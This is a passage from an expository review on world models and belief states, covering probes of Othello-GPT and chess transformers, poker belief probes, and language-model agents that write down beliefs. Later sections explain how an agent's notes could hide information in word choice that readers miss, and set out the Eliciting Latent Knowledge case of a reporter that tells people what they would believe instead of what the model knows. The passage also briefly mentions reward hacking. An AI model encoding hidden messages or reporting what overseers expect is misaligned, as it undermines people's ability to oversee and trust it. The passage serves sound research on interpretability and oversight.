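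A world model is *learned* if no function from the same simple class recovers it directly from the input. For example, if a network reads the positions of a moving ball at regular intervals, the ball's average velocity between two readings is proportional to the difference between them, so finding it in the activations with a linear probe does not show that the network learned anything. In Othello, a square outside the centre is empty unless its symbol appears in the list of moves, which a linear function of the input can check. A model of which squares are empty is therefore not learned in this sense, but a model of the discs' colours is, because later moves can change a disc's colour repeatedly.

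Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is a practical way to test the same condition. The 2022 comparison supports the claim for MLP probes. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", Nanda and colleagues report at most 37% accuracy on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would score higher, so this figure probably underestimates what an untrained network's activations contain.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output. If a network's task is to output the board, finding the board in its activations is unsurprising, and the board is not emergent. This sense of the word doesn't depend on whether an ability appears suddenly during training.

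A world model is *causal* in the strong sense if it determines the network's entire output, and in the weaker sense if it determines some chosen aspect of that output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had one neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron at different values, so the neuron controlled the text's sentiment, although it could not determine the next letter. Othello-GPT meets the weaker version because its predictions of legal moves match the altered board with few errors.

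### What state labels do to the claim

Suppose the developers had given Othello-GPT an extra head and trained it to output the board. The world model could still be learned, because the input contains only moves and the network would have to compute the discs' colours from them. It could also be causal. But it could not be emergent, because the network would have been trained explicitly to represent the board.

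If the developers removed the head after training and counted only the predicted moves as output, the condition might formally hold, but the labels would still have trained the network to represent the board. The condition supports the claim that the board representation emerged without supervision only if "output" includes everything that had a training target. The same applies to the belief network in Hanabi.

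Labels do not guarantee the causal condition either. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games. Half also had a linear head trained on labels to output the piece on every square. The researchers hoped the labels would help the models make legal moves more reliably, but found a negligible effect.

The models often made illegal moves that the decoded board would have ruled out. In models trained on the three largest collections of games, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves made under one type of test would have been legal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients, which showed how the activations would have to change to improve the board prediction and the move prediction, respectively. The gradients were almost perpendicular, and the researchers conclude that the two predictions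 rely on separate parts of the activations.

The gradient evidence is weak, because two random directions in 768-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The researchers also read the board only from the last layer, where the model has little left to compute except the move. An earlier layer might have used the board and left behind a copy that had no further effect on the move. In Othello, successful interventions changed several layers. The chess result therefore shows that labels at the last layer did not make the moves depend on the labelled board, but it leaves open whether a board represented elsewhere in the network affects them.

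### How far the legal moves fix the board

Othello-GPT is a hard case for the emergent condition because its task is to predict legal moves, which contain information about the board. If legal moves determined the board completely, a network that predicted them well would have to represent the board.

The set of legal moves does not determine the board, even after the first move. White has the same three replies (C4, C6 and E6) whether black opens at C5 or D6, although the two boards differ.

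A row of four squares, with the first empty and discs on the other three, illustrates how much the legal moves reveal about colours. Each disc is "mine" or "theirs", which gives eight patterns. Considering only this row, the player to move may play on the empty square if the disc next to it is "theirs" and at least one of the other two is "mine". Three of the eight patterns meet this condition. If all eight are equally likely, learning whether the move is legal provides about 0.95 of the 3 bits needed to identify the pattern. Other lines through the same discs provide more information.

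This information dwindles as the board fills. Each empty square is either a legal move or not, so ten empty squares allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of legal moves. The other 54 squares hold discs, which can be coloured in 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion, ways. Legal play can't reach all of these colourings, but many boards must share the same legal moves, and no function of the legal moves alone can tell those boards apart.

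The emergent condition therefore holds for the complete board during much of the game, but not for the part that determines the current legal moves, because the output already contains that information. So a sceptic can ask whether the network represents the whole board or only enough of it to predict the next move.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported some support for the second answer. They took networks that predicted Othello moves well and trained them further to output the board. Even when the resulting board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. This is compatible with the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy, because if errors on different squares were independent, it would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time.

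### Testing sequences and new tasks

A network can predict the next move with high accuracy without tracking the state. Suppose a network must predict the moves of a token on a line of five squares, where each step is "left", "right" or "stay", and the token cannot leave the line. A network that always predicts "stay" never makes an illegal prediction, and it can do this without representing the token's position.

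In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed tests that use longer sequences. The *compression* test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same Othello board. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network fails if the researchers find a continuation that it accepts after only one. The *distinction* test takes two different boards and checks whether the network recognises which continuations are legal on one but not the other. According to Balogh and Jelasity, these tests showed that generative models had failed to learn the true rules.

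In these tests, a network accepts a continuation if it gives each move in the continuation more than a chosen probability, and the results depend on this definition. With a threshold of 1%, a network fails if it gives a legal move 1.1% after one list and 0.9% after the other, even if it represents the same board both times. A network trained on skilled play may also give a legal but terrible move almost no probability.

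In a 2025 study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues test what a network learns from further training. In their *inductive-bias probe*, they assign 0 or 1 at random to each of a set of Othello boards and train the network further on 100 examples. They repeat this with 100 such datasets and examine the network's outputs for new lists of moves. One score measures whether lists that lead to the same board get the same output. The other measures whether lists that lead to different boards get different outputs. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

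| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not previously trained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. The transformer was also more likely to confuse different boards if they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.458 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves.

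The first score is better evidence against a general board model than the second. A network that represented the board perfectly might still give similar answers for similar boards, which would lower the second score. It would be less likely to give different answers for the same board.

Other results in the same study support the view that the transformer had learned about the board. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks to decide which colour had more discs, a transformer already trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It also did better at comparing the halves of the board and at counting discs along the edge. Learning to predict moves had evidently produced something useful for other questions about the board, even though the test with random labels did not detect it.

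The researchers found a clearer failure with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations used Newton's laws, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After further training to predict this force, the transformer's answers did not follow the formula. The researchers used a program to search for the equation that best described the answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different equations, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. When they repeated the search on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time.

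A planet's path is smooth and regular, so a network can continue it accurately without representing the force that produces it. There is no equally simple way to continue an Othello game, which may be why training on Othello leaves more of the true state in the network's activations.

### Driving chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity looked for direct counterexamples. They call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. A single illegal move shows that a model is unsound, and the test needs no probability threshold.

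Their most effective opponent looks one step ahead and always plays the legal move that makes the model assign the highest probability to some illegal reply. Each test began from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data.

None of the 24 models was sound. Models trained on the three largest collections had made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Yet one of them, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. Even against an opponent that moved at random, it made one in 67% of games.

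A model trained on 16 million human games looked much better, failing in just under 40% of games against the strongest opponent. When the games began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening, it failed in 86% of them. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had seemed reliable because it steered games towards familiar positions.

In this harder test, the board head reduced the failure rate from 86% to 80% against the strongest opponent and from 50% to 34% against a random opponent. The labels may therefore have helped a little in unfamiliar positions, although this was only one pair of models.

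Many models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. A rule that used only the current board should not fail at that point, so the models must have relied partly on the length of the game or something related to it.

### Local rules and partial models

These failures fit a 2024 analysis, cited by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, that described Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. A heuristic here is a rule that works in many positions but not all. For example, late in a game, the network might treat an empty square surrounded by opposing discs as legal even when the player to move has no disc beyond them.

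A network can have a world model and still use local rules. The rule for a legal move in Othello is local, since it concerns only the lines through one square. A network could represent the whole board and apply many local rules to individual lines. This would explain why the interventions worked on unreachable boards, where individual lines can still resemble lines from training even though the whole position cannot occur. The successful interventions therefore show that the network uses the decoded squares, but not that it applies one general rule to them.

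Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with brittle heuristics. Their equations need to hold only approximately, and a world model that meets them approximately explains only part of the network's behaviour. They also define a *local* world model, which holds for a limited set of situations, and speculate that this is the most researchers can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

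This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim too easy to defend if researchers choose the limits after seeing the results. They could exclude every position where the network failed and call the rest its local world model. Researchers need to set the limits first, then test the network on new cases within them. The test on unreachable boards met a version of this standard, because the researchers specified those boards as a separate and harder group.

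By that standard, Othello-GPT has a partial model of the board's state that affects its moves. It is less certain that it has a model in the stronger sense, of how actions change the state. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction for one flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped. So the network represents some effects of a move, but this doesn't show that it can simulate moves ahead. The case for a world model is weaker for the orbit transformer, which made excellent predictions without a consistent model of force.

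### From a board to a belief in poker

In poker, the history a player observes does not determine the true state, so the network would need to represent a belief over possible states rather than a single state. In Texas Hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared cards. A player's bets provide evidence about their private cards.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on more than two million simulated six-player poker hands. The simulated players estimated their chances of winning and followed scripts with randomly chosen styles, which determined things like how often they bluffed. The transformer received text records of the cards and bets with some symbols blanked out, and learned to fill in the blanks.

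The researchers first probed for the rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and an MLP about 98%. Like the Othello board, a hand's rank has to be computed, but it follows with certainty from the player's own cards and the shared ones, so this result is not evidence of a belief about anyone else's cards.

They then hid all the private cards except one player's and trained an MLP to predict that player's *equity*, the estimated chance of winning. Its predictions correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, explaining about 35% of the variance. The activations therefore contain some information about who is likely to win.

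Equity is a single number, and many different beliefs about the opponents' cards can produce the same one. If the simulations behind the labels deal random cards to the opponents, equity depends only on the visible cards and the number of opponents, so a network could predict it without learning anything from how the opponents bet.

The MLP probes also leave the "learned" condition untested. For Othello-GPT, probing an untrained network showed that an MLP could not recover the board from just any mixture of the moves. Kamel and colleagues report no such baseline. It matters here because both kinds of information were clearest in the early layers, close to the input. They also report no interventions, so the causal condition is untested too.

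Whether the transformer meets the emergent condition depends on which symbols the researchers blanked out. The hand records include private cards. If those were among the blanks, the transformer was trained to predict hidden cards from the rest of the record, as the Hanabi belief network was, so a belief about those cards would be a response to its training target.

In an appendix, Kamel and colleagues argue that linear probes should be able to read a belief, because the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief. This makes predictions linear in the belief, but it doesn't make the belief linear in the activations. In the two-door problem, for example, the belief of the agent that only counts readings is a nonlinear function of its count. So needing an MLP to read a belief doesn't prove that the belief is missing. Similarly, the first linear probes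 on Othello failed only because they were trained to label pieces as black or white.

The researchers also found triangular shapes in the activations and compared them with the belief geometries of Shai and colleagues. But nobody had predicted these triangles before training. Like the shapes in Gemma, they may reflect distinct categories rather than uncertainty.

The simulated players follow known scripts, so researchers could test this more directly. They could deal the hidden cards many times, keep the deals in which the scripts would have produced the observed bets, and count how often each opposing hand occurs. These frequencies would approximate the exact belief. They could then compare games in which the player sees the same cards but an opponent bets differently. If the transformer has a belief about that opponent's hand, the output of a probe for the hand should change with the bets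 by about as much as the exact belief does.

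## Language-model agents that write down their beliefs

In a language-model agent, a program describes the situation to a language model, carries out the action the model writes in reply, and sends back the result as more text. The agent's history is usually the growing record of these exchanges in the model's prompt. Before acting, the model can also write down what it believes, such as "the knife is on the countertop". People can read this statement without a probe, but the agent may not act on it. Whether it does depends largely on what else is in the prompt.

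### Beside the history or instead of it

Suppose a language model plays the two-door game and has received two "left" readings. It writes "left door, probability 0.94" and then opens the left door. One version of the agent has both the readings and this note in its prompt when it chooses a door, while another has only the note.

Suppose someone changes the note to "right door, probability 0.94" before the agent acts. The first version can still see two "left" readings, so it can ignore the note and open the left door. The second version has no other information about the readings. If it normally opens the more probable door, it will open the door on the right.

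The first version follows a policy π(a | h, b), where h is the history and b is the written belief. Some such policies play perfectly while ignoring b. The second version follows π(a | b). If it ignored b, it would have to treat every history alike and would find the object only half the time. So if it does better than that, its actions must depend on b.

### The history bypass

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, use the term *history bypass* for a model predicting from the history instead of from the state it wrote down. They studied this in language models that predict the next observation in text games but do not choose actions. Their remedy, *strict mediation*, splits the prediction into three steps. The model first reads the history and writes down the current state. It then writes the next state from that text and the action, and finally writes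 the predicted observation from the next state and the action. It has no access to the history in the last two steps.

A strictly mediated model predicts the next observation from its text, without seeing the history. If its predictions are perfect, the text must contain everything in the history that matters for them. Otherwise, two histories that require different predictions could lead to the same text, and the model would get at least one wrong. A "leaky" model, which sees both the text and the history, can predict perfectly even if it writes the same uninformative sentence every time.

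The guarantee covers only the next observation. A text could pass the test and still fail to distinguish beliefs that differ only in what they predict about later observations, like those in the random-bit process of Shai and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues trained models on logs from TextWorld, a set of games with up to twelve rooms, and ScienceWorld, in which the player carries out school science experiments. Training mainly rewarded accurate predictions of the next observation, with smaller rewards for compact, well-formed states. They used the true states only for evaluation, so the models had no state labels during training. However, they restricted the written facts to a vocabulary that matched the simulator's, which gave the models the simulator's categories.

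On TextWorld observations that take at least four facts to describe, the leaky and strict versions of the largest model (32 billion parameters) predicted about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.693 and 0.706. Their written states differed more, scoring 0.425 for the leaky version and 0.531 for the strict version when compared with the true facts needed for the next observation. The leaky version could make up for its poorer text by looking at the history.

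The largest improvement in the written states for one-step prediction was 57%, for a 4-billion-parameter model on the hardest ScienceWorld observations. This is weaker evidence of a bypass because the strict model also predicted much better there (0.728 against 0.356), so the leaky model was not making up for poor text by using the history well. Strict mediation also did not make the text complete, since even a score of 0.531 means many facts are missing or wrong.

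### Acting from a summary

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) applied the same restriction to agents that act in *ABBEL*, which calls the language model twice at each step. In the first call, the model receives the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, and writes an updated belief. In the second, it receives the task instructions and the updated belief, and chooses an action.

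The researchers first tried this on three existing models without further training. The tasks included Wordle, Mastermind, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. In many cases, the agents did worse than when they had the full history. The largest drops in success were 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The written beliefs often showed why. A model might wrongly write that a secret code had no repeated digits, or record a guess it had never made. The error then carried over from one belief to the next. An agent with the full history could use it to correct the error, but an ABBEL agent couldn't do so until a new observation contradicted the belief.

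Lidayan and colleagues also tested agents that wrote beliefs and kept the history. These agents generally did better than ABBEL where ABBEL had fallen well behind. In their reasoning, the models often worked out their beliefs again from the history instead of relying on the ones they had written, which shows how an agent can bypass its written beliefs.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three-character codes. Some agents learned only from task reward, while others also received a grade for each written belief. A program worked out from the history which characters were still possible at each position, then gave the belief a 1 if it matched exactly and a 0 otherwise.

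| What the agent acts from | Training | Wrong guesses per game | Longest prompt and reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | None | 12.8 | 2,300 |
| Full history | Task reward | 9.7 | 2,050 |
| Written belief | None | 14.1 | 940 |
| Written belief | Task reward | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| Written belief | Task reward and belief grades | 9.0 | 800 |

The grades supervised the written belief as state labels supervise a belief head, but they were computed from the history and the rules, without using the secret code. An exact belief is computed the same way, but the grades covered only part of it. If a 4 must be in either the second or the third position, the lists show that it is possible in both but not that one of them must contain it. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the graded agents and the full-history agents made the same number of wrong guesses, 8.3.

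For most tasks, no program can compute the right belief. Lidayan and colleagues studied one task in which the agent questions a simulated user and then writes a Python function. They graded each belief by how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest answer from it. When this grade was added to the task reward, the code passed 47.9% of hidden tests, up from 45.5% with task reward alone. Agents with the full history passed 51.9%.

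The agent in *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) keeps selected parts of the history word for word. Its belief contains the user's request, a short description of the current stage of the task, the actions it has already tried at that stage, the actions available, and any observations it has chosen to save. The agent also always sees the latest observation, so its action can depend directly on that observation, whatever it has written about its progress.

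PABU learned from recordings of successful attempts. Another language model went through each recording, described its stages and marked the observations that the agent would need later, and people checked the results. These labels describe progress instead of the true state, and Jiang and colleagues say that the belief is not a probability estimate. The annotating model also had the whole recording to work from, so in a kitchen task it could mark the sight of a mug as worth saving because the agent needed the mug ten steps later.

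Across eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, which Jiang and colleagues report as 23.9% better than the best earlier models that used the full history. It took 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. But the training also replaced actions that made no progress with the next useful action, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the belief. Jiang and colleagues also tested PABU with parts removed and report that both the progress descriptions and the selective memory were necessary.

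### Probabilities from outside the model

In the *Belief-State Engine* of Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), a program separate from the language model computes the exact belief with Bayes' rule from a known model of the environment. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities. The belief is not trained on states or on task success.

Chattopadhayay and Halder hide the history from the language model because the wording of the history can affect how the model acts. The readings "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.94, but a model given the readings as text may act differently after each. If the model is given only "0.94", it cannot distinguish the two histories.

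They prove that the combined agent's policy depends on the history only through the belief, as long as the history stays hidden. There is always an optimal policy of this form, but bad policies can have it too. For example, a language model that opened a door at a belief of 0.6 would meet the condition but lose many points.

Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the engine with six alternatives, including a language model that tracked its beliefs in words, on the tiger problem and a simulated attack on a computer network. They report better returns, calibration and consistency on both tests. The better calibration is unsurprising, because the probabilities come from the filter and the filter has the correct dynamics. But the filter still has to be programmed correctly. They mention that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper left out the step that allows for changes in the true state.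 In the two-door game with a 10% chance of switching, that mistake would give a probability of 0.94 after two "left" readings instead of 0.92.

A number attached to a written belief need not be a probability in this sense. BeliefMem, a memory system that Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Belief Memory*, stores rival explanations side by side. After a web service times out, for example, it might keep both "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests". This stops the agent from settling on the first explanation and never trying the service again. Each new piece of supporting evidence with strength Δ changes an explanation's stored value p to

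1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. If both explanations start at 0.5 and the next timeout supports each with strength 0.5, both rise to 0.75, although they can't both have a 75% chance of being the one true cause. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these values are not posterior probabilities over mutually exclusive explanations. An agent may still benefit from seeing the alternatives, but a reader should not take 0.75 as a forecast without checking how often such entries turn out to be true.

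In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a belief improves decisions. They wrote the beliefs and update rules by hand for three text games and left the language models unchanged. In ALFWorld, where the agent looks for household objects, it could ask "where is the mug?" and receive a ranked list of places.

The belief initially assigns equal probability to every place where the game might put the object. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find it, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the others. If there are ten possible places and the agent has searched four without finding the object, each of the other six has a probability of 1/6.

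Kumar and colleagues report that access to beliefs improved performance, even when agents also had a tool that checks whether a planned action is possible. They changed only what the agents could consult, so the access must have caused the improvement. But in ALFWorld the remaining places all have the same probability, so ranking them adds nothing. An agent that consults the beliefs effectively gets a list of possible places it hasn't searched, based partly on knowledge of how the game places objects. The benefit may come mostly from this knowledge and from keeping better track of where the agent has searched, and little from the probabilities.

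### Measuring belief over twenty questions

Researchers can also measure a belief that the agent never writes down. In Twenty Questions, an agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each answer, researchers can calculate the probability that the language model would give to the secret word if asked to name it.

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* reports that recent Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs in this game, even when the researchers controlled for question quality. Fine-tuning taught the models to make coherent updates. The measurements also helped detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

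In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models records of games in which another model had asked the questions. More encouragingly, the probability the models assigned to the correct word rose steadily on average, and it rose faster in successful games.

The two findings may be compatible. A probability that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 moves in the right direction, but if the answers justify 0.5, the model has updated far too little. With a known list of equally likely words and reliable answers, researchers could compute the correct probability for each word that still fits by dividing 1 by the number of such words. Without that value for comparison, they can see that the belief improved but not whether it improved enough.

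Auzina and colleagues also used the measurement for training. If bₜ is the probability of the correct word at turn t, the change in belief is

ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁

The agent receives extra reward in proportion to this change when it is positive, along with a reward for winning. A question that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.004 scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Because negative changes don't reduce the reward, the agent collects another 1.39 if the probability falls back to 0.001 and rises to 0.004 again. Penalties for repetition and extra turns discourage this.

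The 4-billion-parameter model won 13% of games before reinforcement learning, 24% after training with only an outcome reward, and 34% with the belief reward. Training did use the true state, because calculating the belief reward requires the secret word. But the reward reinforced useful questions and did not directly train the model to give the word a higher probability.

The belief reward raised the smaller model's success rate from 10% to 25%, but the model's measured belief grew at about the same rate as before. One possible reason is that the measure depends on a particular prompt and on the exact word, while the agent may use its information in other ways when it chooses a question.

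### When an observation fails to change the belief

An agent can also keep an outdated belief even when the relevant observation is in its prompt. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this failure to update *belief inertia*. In an example from their paper, *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an agent in a simulated home sees a knife on a countertop, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and keeps searching.

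To measure it, they added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether a key is in a box. They call this probing, although they didn't train a readout of the activations. They took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. They then subtracted the same difference for the question without the history, to correct for questions the model tends to answer "yes" whatever has happened.

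The researchers applied the measure to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. Before the action that led to the observation, the model's average belief was close to neutral. After the action but before its result, the model leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The observation then moved it only slightly towards the right one. Because the researchers selected cases in which the observation was ignored, the results don't show how common belief inertia is.

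When Wang, Leong and colleagues added a description of the true state to the history, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. They conclude that the failure to update was the main obstacle. The result fits that explanation, but the intervention did not change the measured belief alone. The added text contained the answer, which could have improved both the agent's reply to the question used to measure its belief and its choice of action.

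In their remedy, the agent writes down what it expects, compares this with the observation, and updates a written belief that replaces the older history. They tested it by prompting alone, by training agents to imitate recorded attempts, and by rewarding task success. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, it raised the success rate of a prompted DeepSeek V3.2 agent from 47.6% to 49.8%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning from 70.8% to 79.1%. Prompting the DeepSeek agent to reflect several times used more text but gave a success rate of only 46.3%, so the extra writing alone doesn't explain the gain.

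According to the formulas in the study, though, the model already has the new observation when it writes what it expected, so it could copy the observation into its "expectation". Asking for the expectation before revealing the observation would rule this out.

### Why agreement is not enough

Wang, Leong and colleagues support their measure by showing that it correlates with the agents' behaviour. This is reassuring, because an answer unrelated to anything the agent did would be a poor measure of its beliefs. But the answer and the action both come from the same model with nearly the same history in its prompt, so they can agree even if neither affects the other.

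A two-door agent might open a door by counting readings, then answer questions by counting them again. After two "left" readings, it opens the left door and reports "left, 0.94". The report may be perfectly calibrated and agree with a later explanation of why the agent opened the door, but deleting the report would not change the action.

Even if an agent writes its belief before acting, the written belief may not affect the action, because the agent's activations could already contain enough information to choose the action. If the history remains in the prompt, researchers need to change the written belief while keeping the history fixed, then check whether the action changes accordingly. If the written belief replaces the history, any information about the past that affects the action must come from that text.

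### Information in the wording

Even then, the agent may not use the text as a person would understand it. Suppose an agent choosing between two doors writes "unsure which door" after two "left" readings and "not sure which door" after two "right" readings. It can't access the history when it acts, so its choice depends entirely on the text. It can still open the correct door 94% of the time, although a person reading the notes would learn nothing about where the object is.

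Longer notes can encode much more. If a note has ten places where either of two words would do, the choices can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions with the same meaning, enough to record ten binary sensor readings in order. Task reward depends only on the actions, so it doesn't discourage such a code.

Some training signals could even encourage a private code. Lidayan and colleagues graded a belief by how well the model could reconstruct an answer from it. The same model wrote and decoded the text, so a private code would have scored well. In another task, they penalised long beliefs, which favours shorthand. They inspected the resulting beliefs and found them understandable. Inspection would expose gibberish, but not a code that used the choice between "unsure" and "not sure" to carry extra information.

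When Gao and colleagues rewarded a model only for predicting observations, most of its written states broke the required format, but its one-step predictions were as good as with the full set of rewards (0.733 against 0.729). Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee text in the form that readers expect. Badly formatted text can still be readable, so the result doesn't prove that the model used a code.

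For one of the rewards in the full set, the researchers removed facts from the written state and rewarded the model according to the share whose removal made the prediction worse. This discourages text that the prediction doesn't use, but removing a fact also removes its wording, so the test doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the fact or its wording.

Two further edits could separate them. Researchers could have another model paraphrase the belief, which should leave the action unchanged, and then alter a stated fact while keeping the style, which should change the action accordingly. The agent that relies on "unsure" and "not sure" would fail the first test, because it would find the object only half the time after paraphrasing.

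## Training a model to report its beliefs when no log holds the answer

Outside games and simulators, there is usually no log of the true state, so people have to provide the labels, and they can label only the situations they understand. Developers would most like to read a model's beliefs in situations people don't understand, where the model may have information that people lack.

Training on logged labels moves a network's output towards the probability that each state is the true one, as in the two-door example. If the labels are people's conclusions, the output moves instead towards the probability that a person would reach each conclusion, which is a good guide to the true state only where people are right.

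### A diamond that may be missing

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and is monitored by a camera. A network called the predictor receives the camera's images so far and a plan of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out a plan that leads to such a video. A plan too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

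To find out whether the diamond is really there, the developers add a *reporter*, an output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. It works like a belief head, except that its labels come from people who have watched the video. The argument that this training can fail has five steps:

1. To predict the video correctly after a plan that tampers with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations.
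2. People can give reliable labels only for episodes they understand, so the training data contain only those.
3. Two different reporters answer every question in those data correctly. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that.
4. The two disagree when a plan fools people. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.
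5. Both have the same training loss, so the labels give no reason to expect the direct translator.

The first step is the easiest to doubt, because a predictor might continue a video of a diamond without representing where the diamond is. The transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without a consistent model of force. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, and they restrict the argument to clear cases. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips. If the predictor correctly forecasts the rip and the empty pedestal behind it, it has used information about the theft, and a report that the diamond is safe contradicts that information.

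The last step is only that the outcome is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail, even if that failure is unlikely. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Suppose people mislabel one episode in 100, and both reporters give 99% probability to their own answer. The human simulator always agrees with the label, so its average loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. The direct translator disagrees with the label once in 100 episodes, and its loss on that episode is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, which raises its average loss to about 0.056.

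### Remedies and counterexamples

Some proposed remedies improve the labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these episodes wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks for every trick people can think of would match the operator's labels and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

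AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor has learned. But gradient descent may need far fewer resources to find useful patterns than any process that has to explain them to people. The predictor could therefore keep using patterns that the people labelling its episodes don't understand, even when those people get as much help as is practical.

People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". In a mild form of this mismatch, Othello-GPT represented discs as "mine" and "theirs" while researchers were looking for black and white. They could find the right translation because they had the true board to check it against.

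The remaining remedies keep the labels and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What training penalises | Why this should favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. |
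| Computing time | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. | Simulating a person may be quick if the training cases are easy. |
| Reading activations that the predictor computes late | A human simulator needs the finished video. | What people will believe may be settled before what is true. |
| Working with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the video. | A human simulator can check which predictor it is reading and output nonsense for all others. |
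| Inconsistent answers in similar episodes | A human simulator reports tampering only where people could see it. | A reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent. |

In the case of the late activations, a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief does next. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore output "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

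These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against the consistency penalty is far from conclusive, and they leave open whether well-chosen training cases could make the penalty on computing time work.

A later proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's activations. A human simulator could get this reward by using the activations as random numbers to choose which of the situations that fit the video to describe.

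### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can also search without labels for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) to do this. CCS turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and runs both through a language model. It then subtracts from each text's activations the average for all texts with the same answer, so that a probe cannot simply detect whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No".

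A linear probe then gave each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimised

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes outputting 0.5 for everything, which would also make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5.

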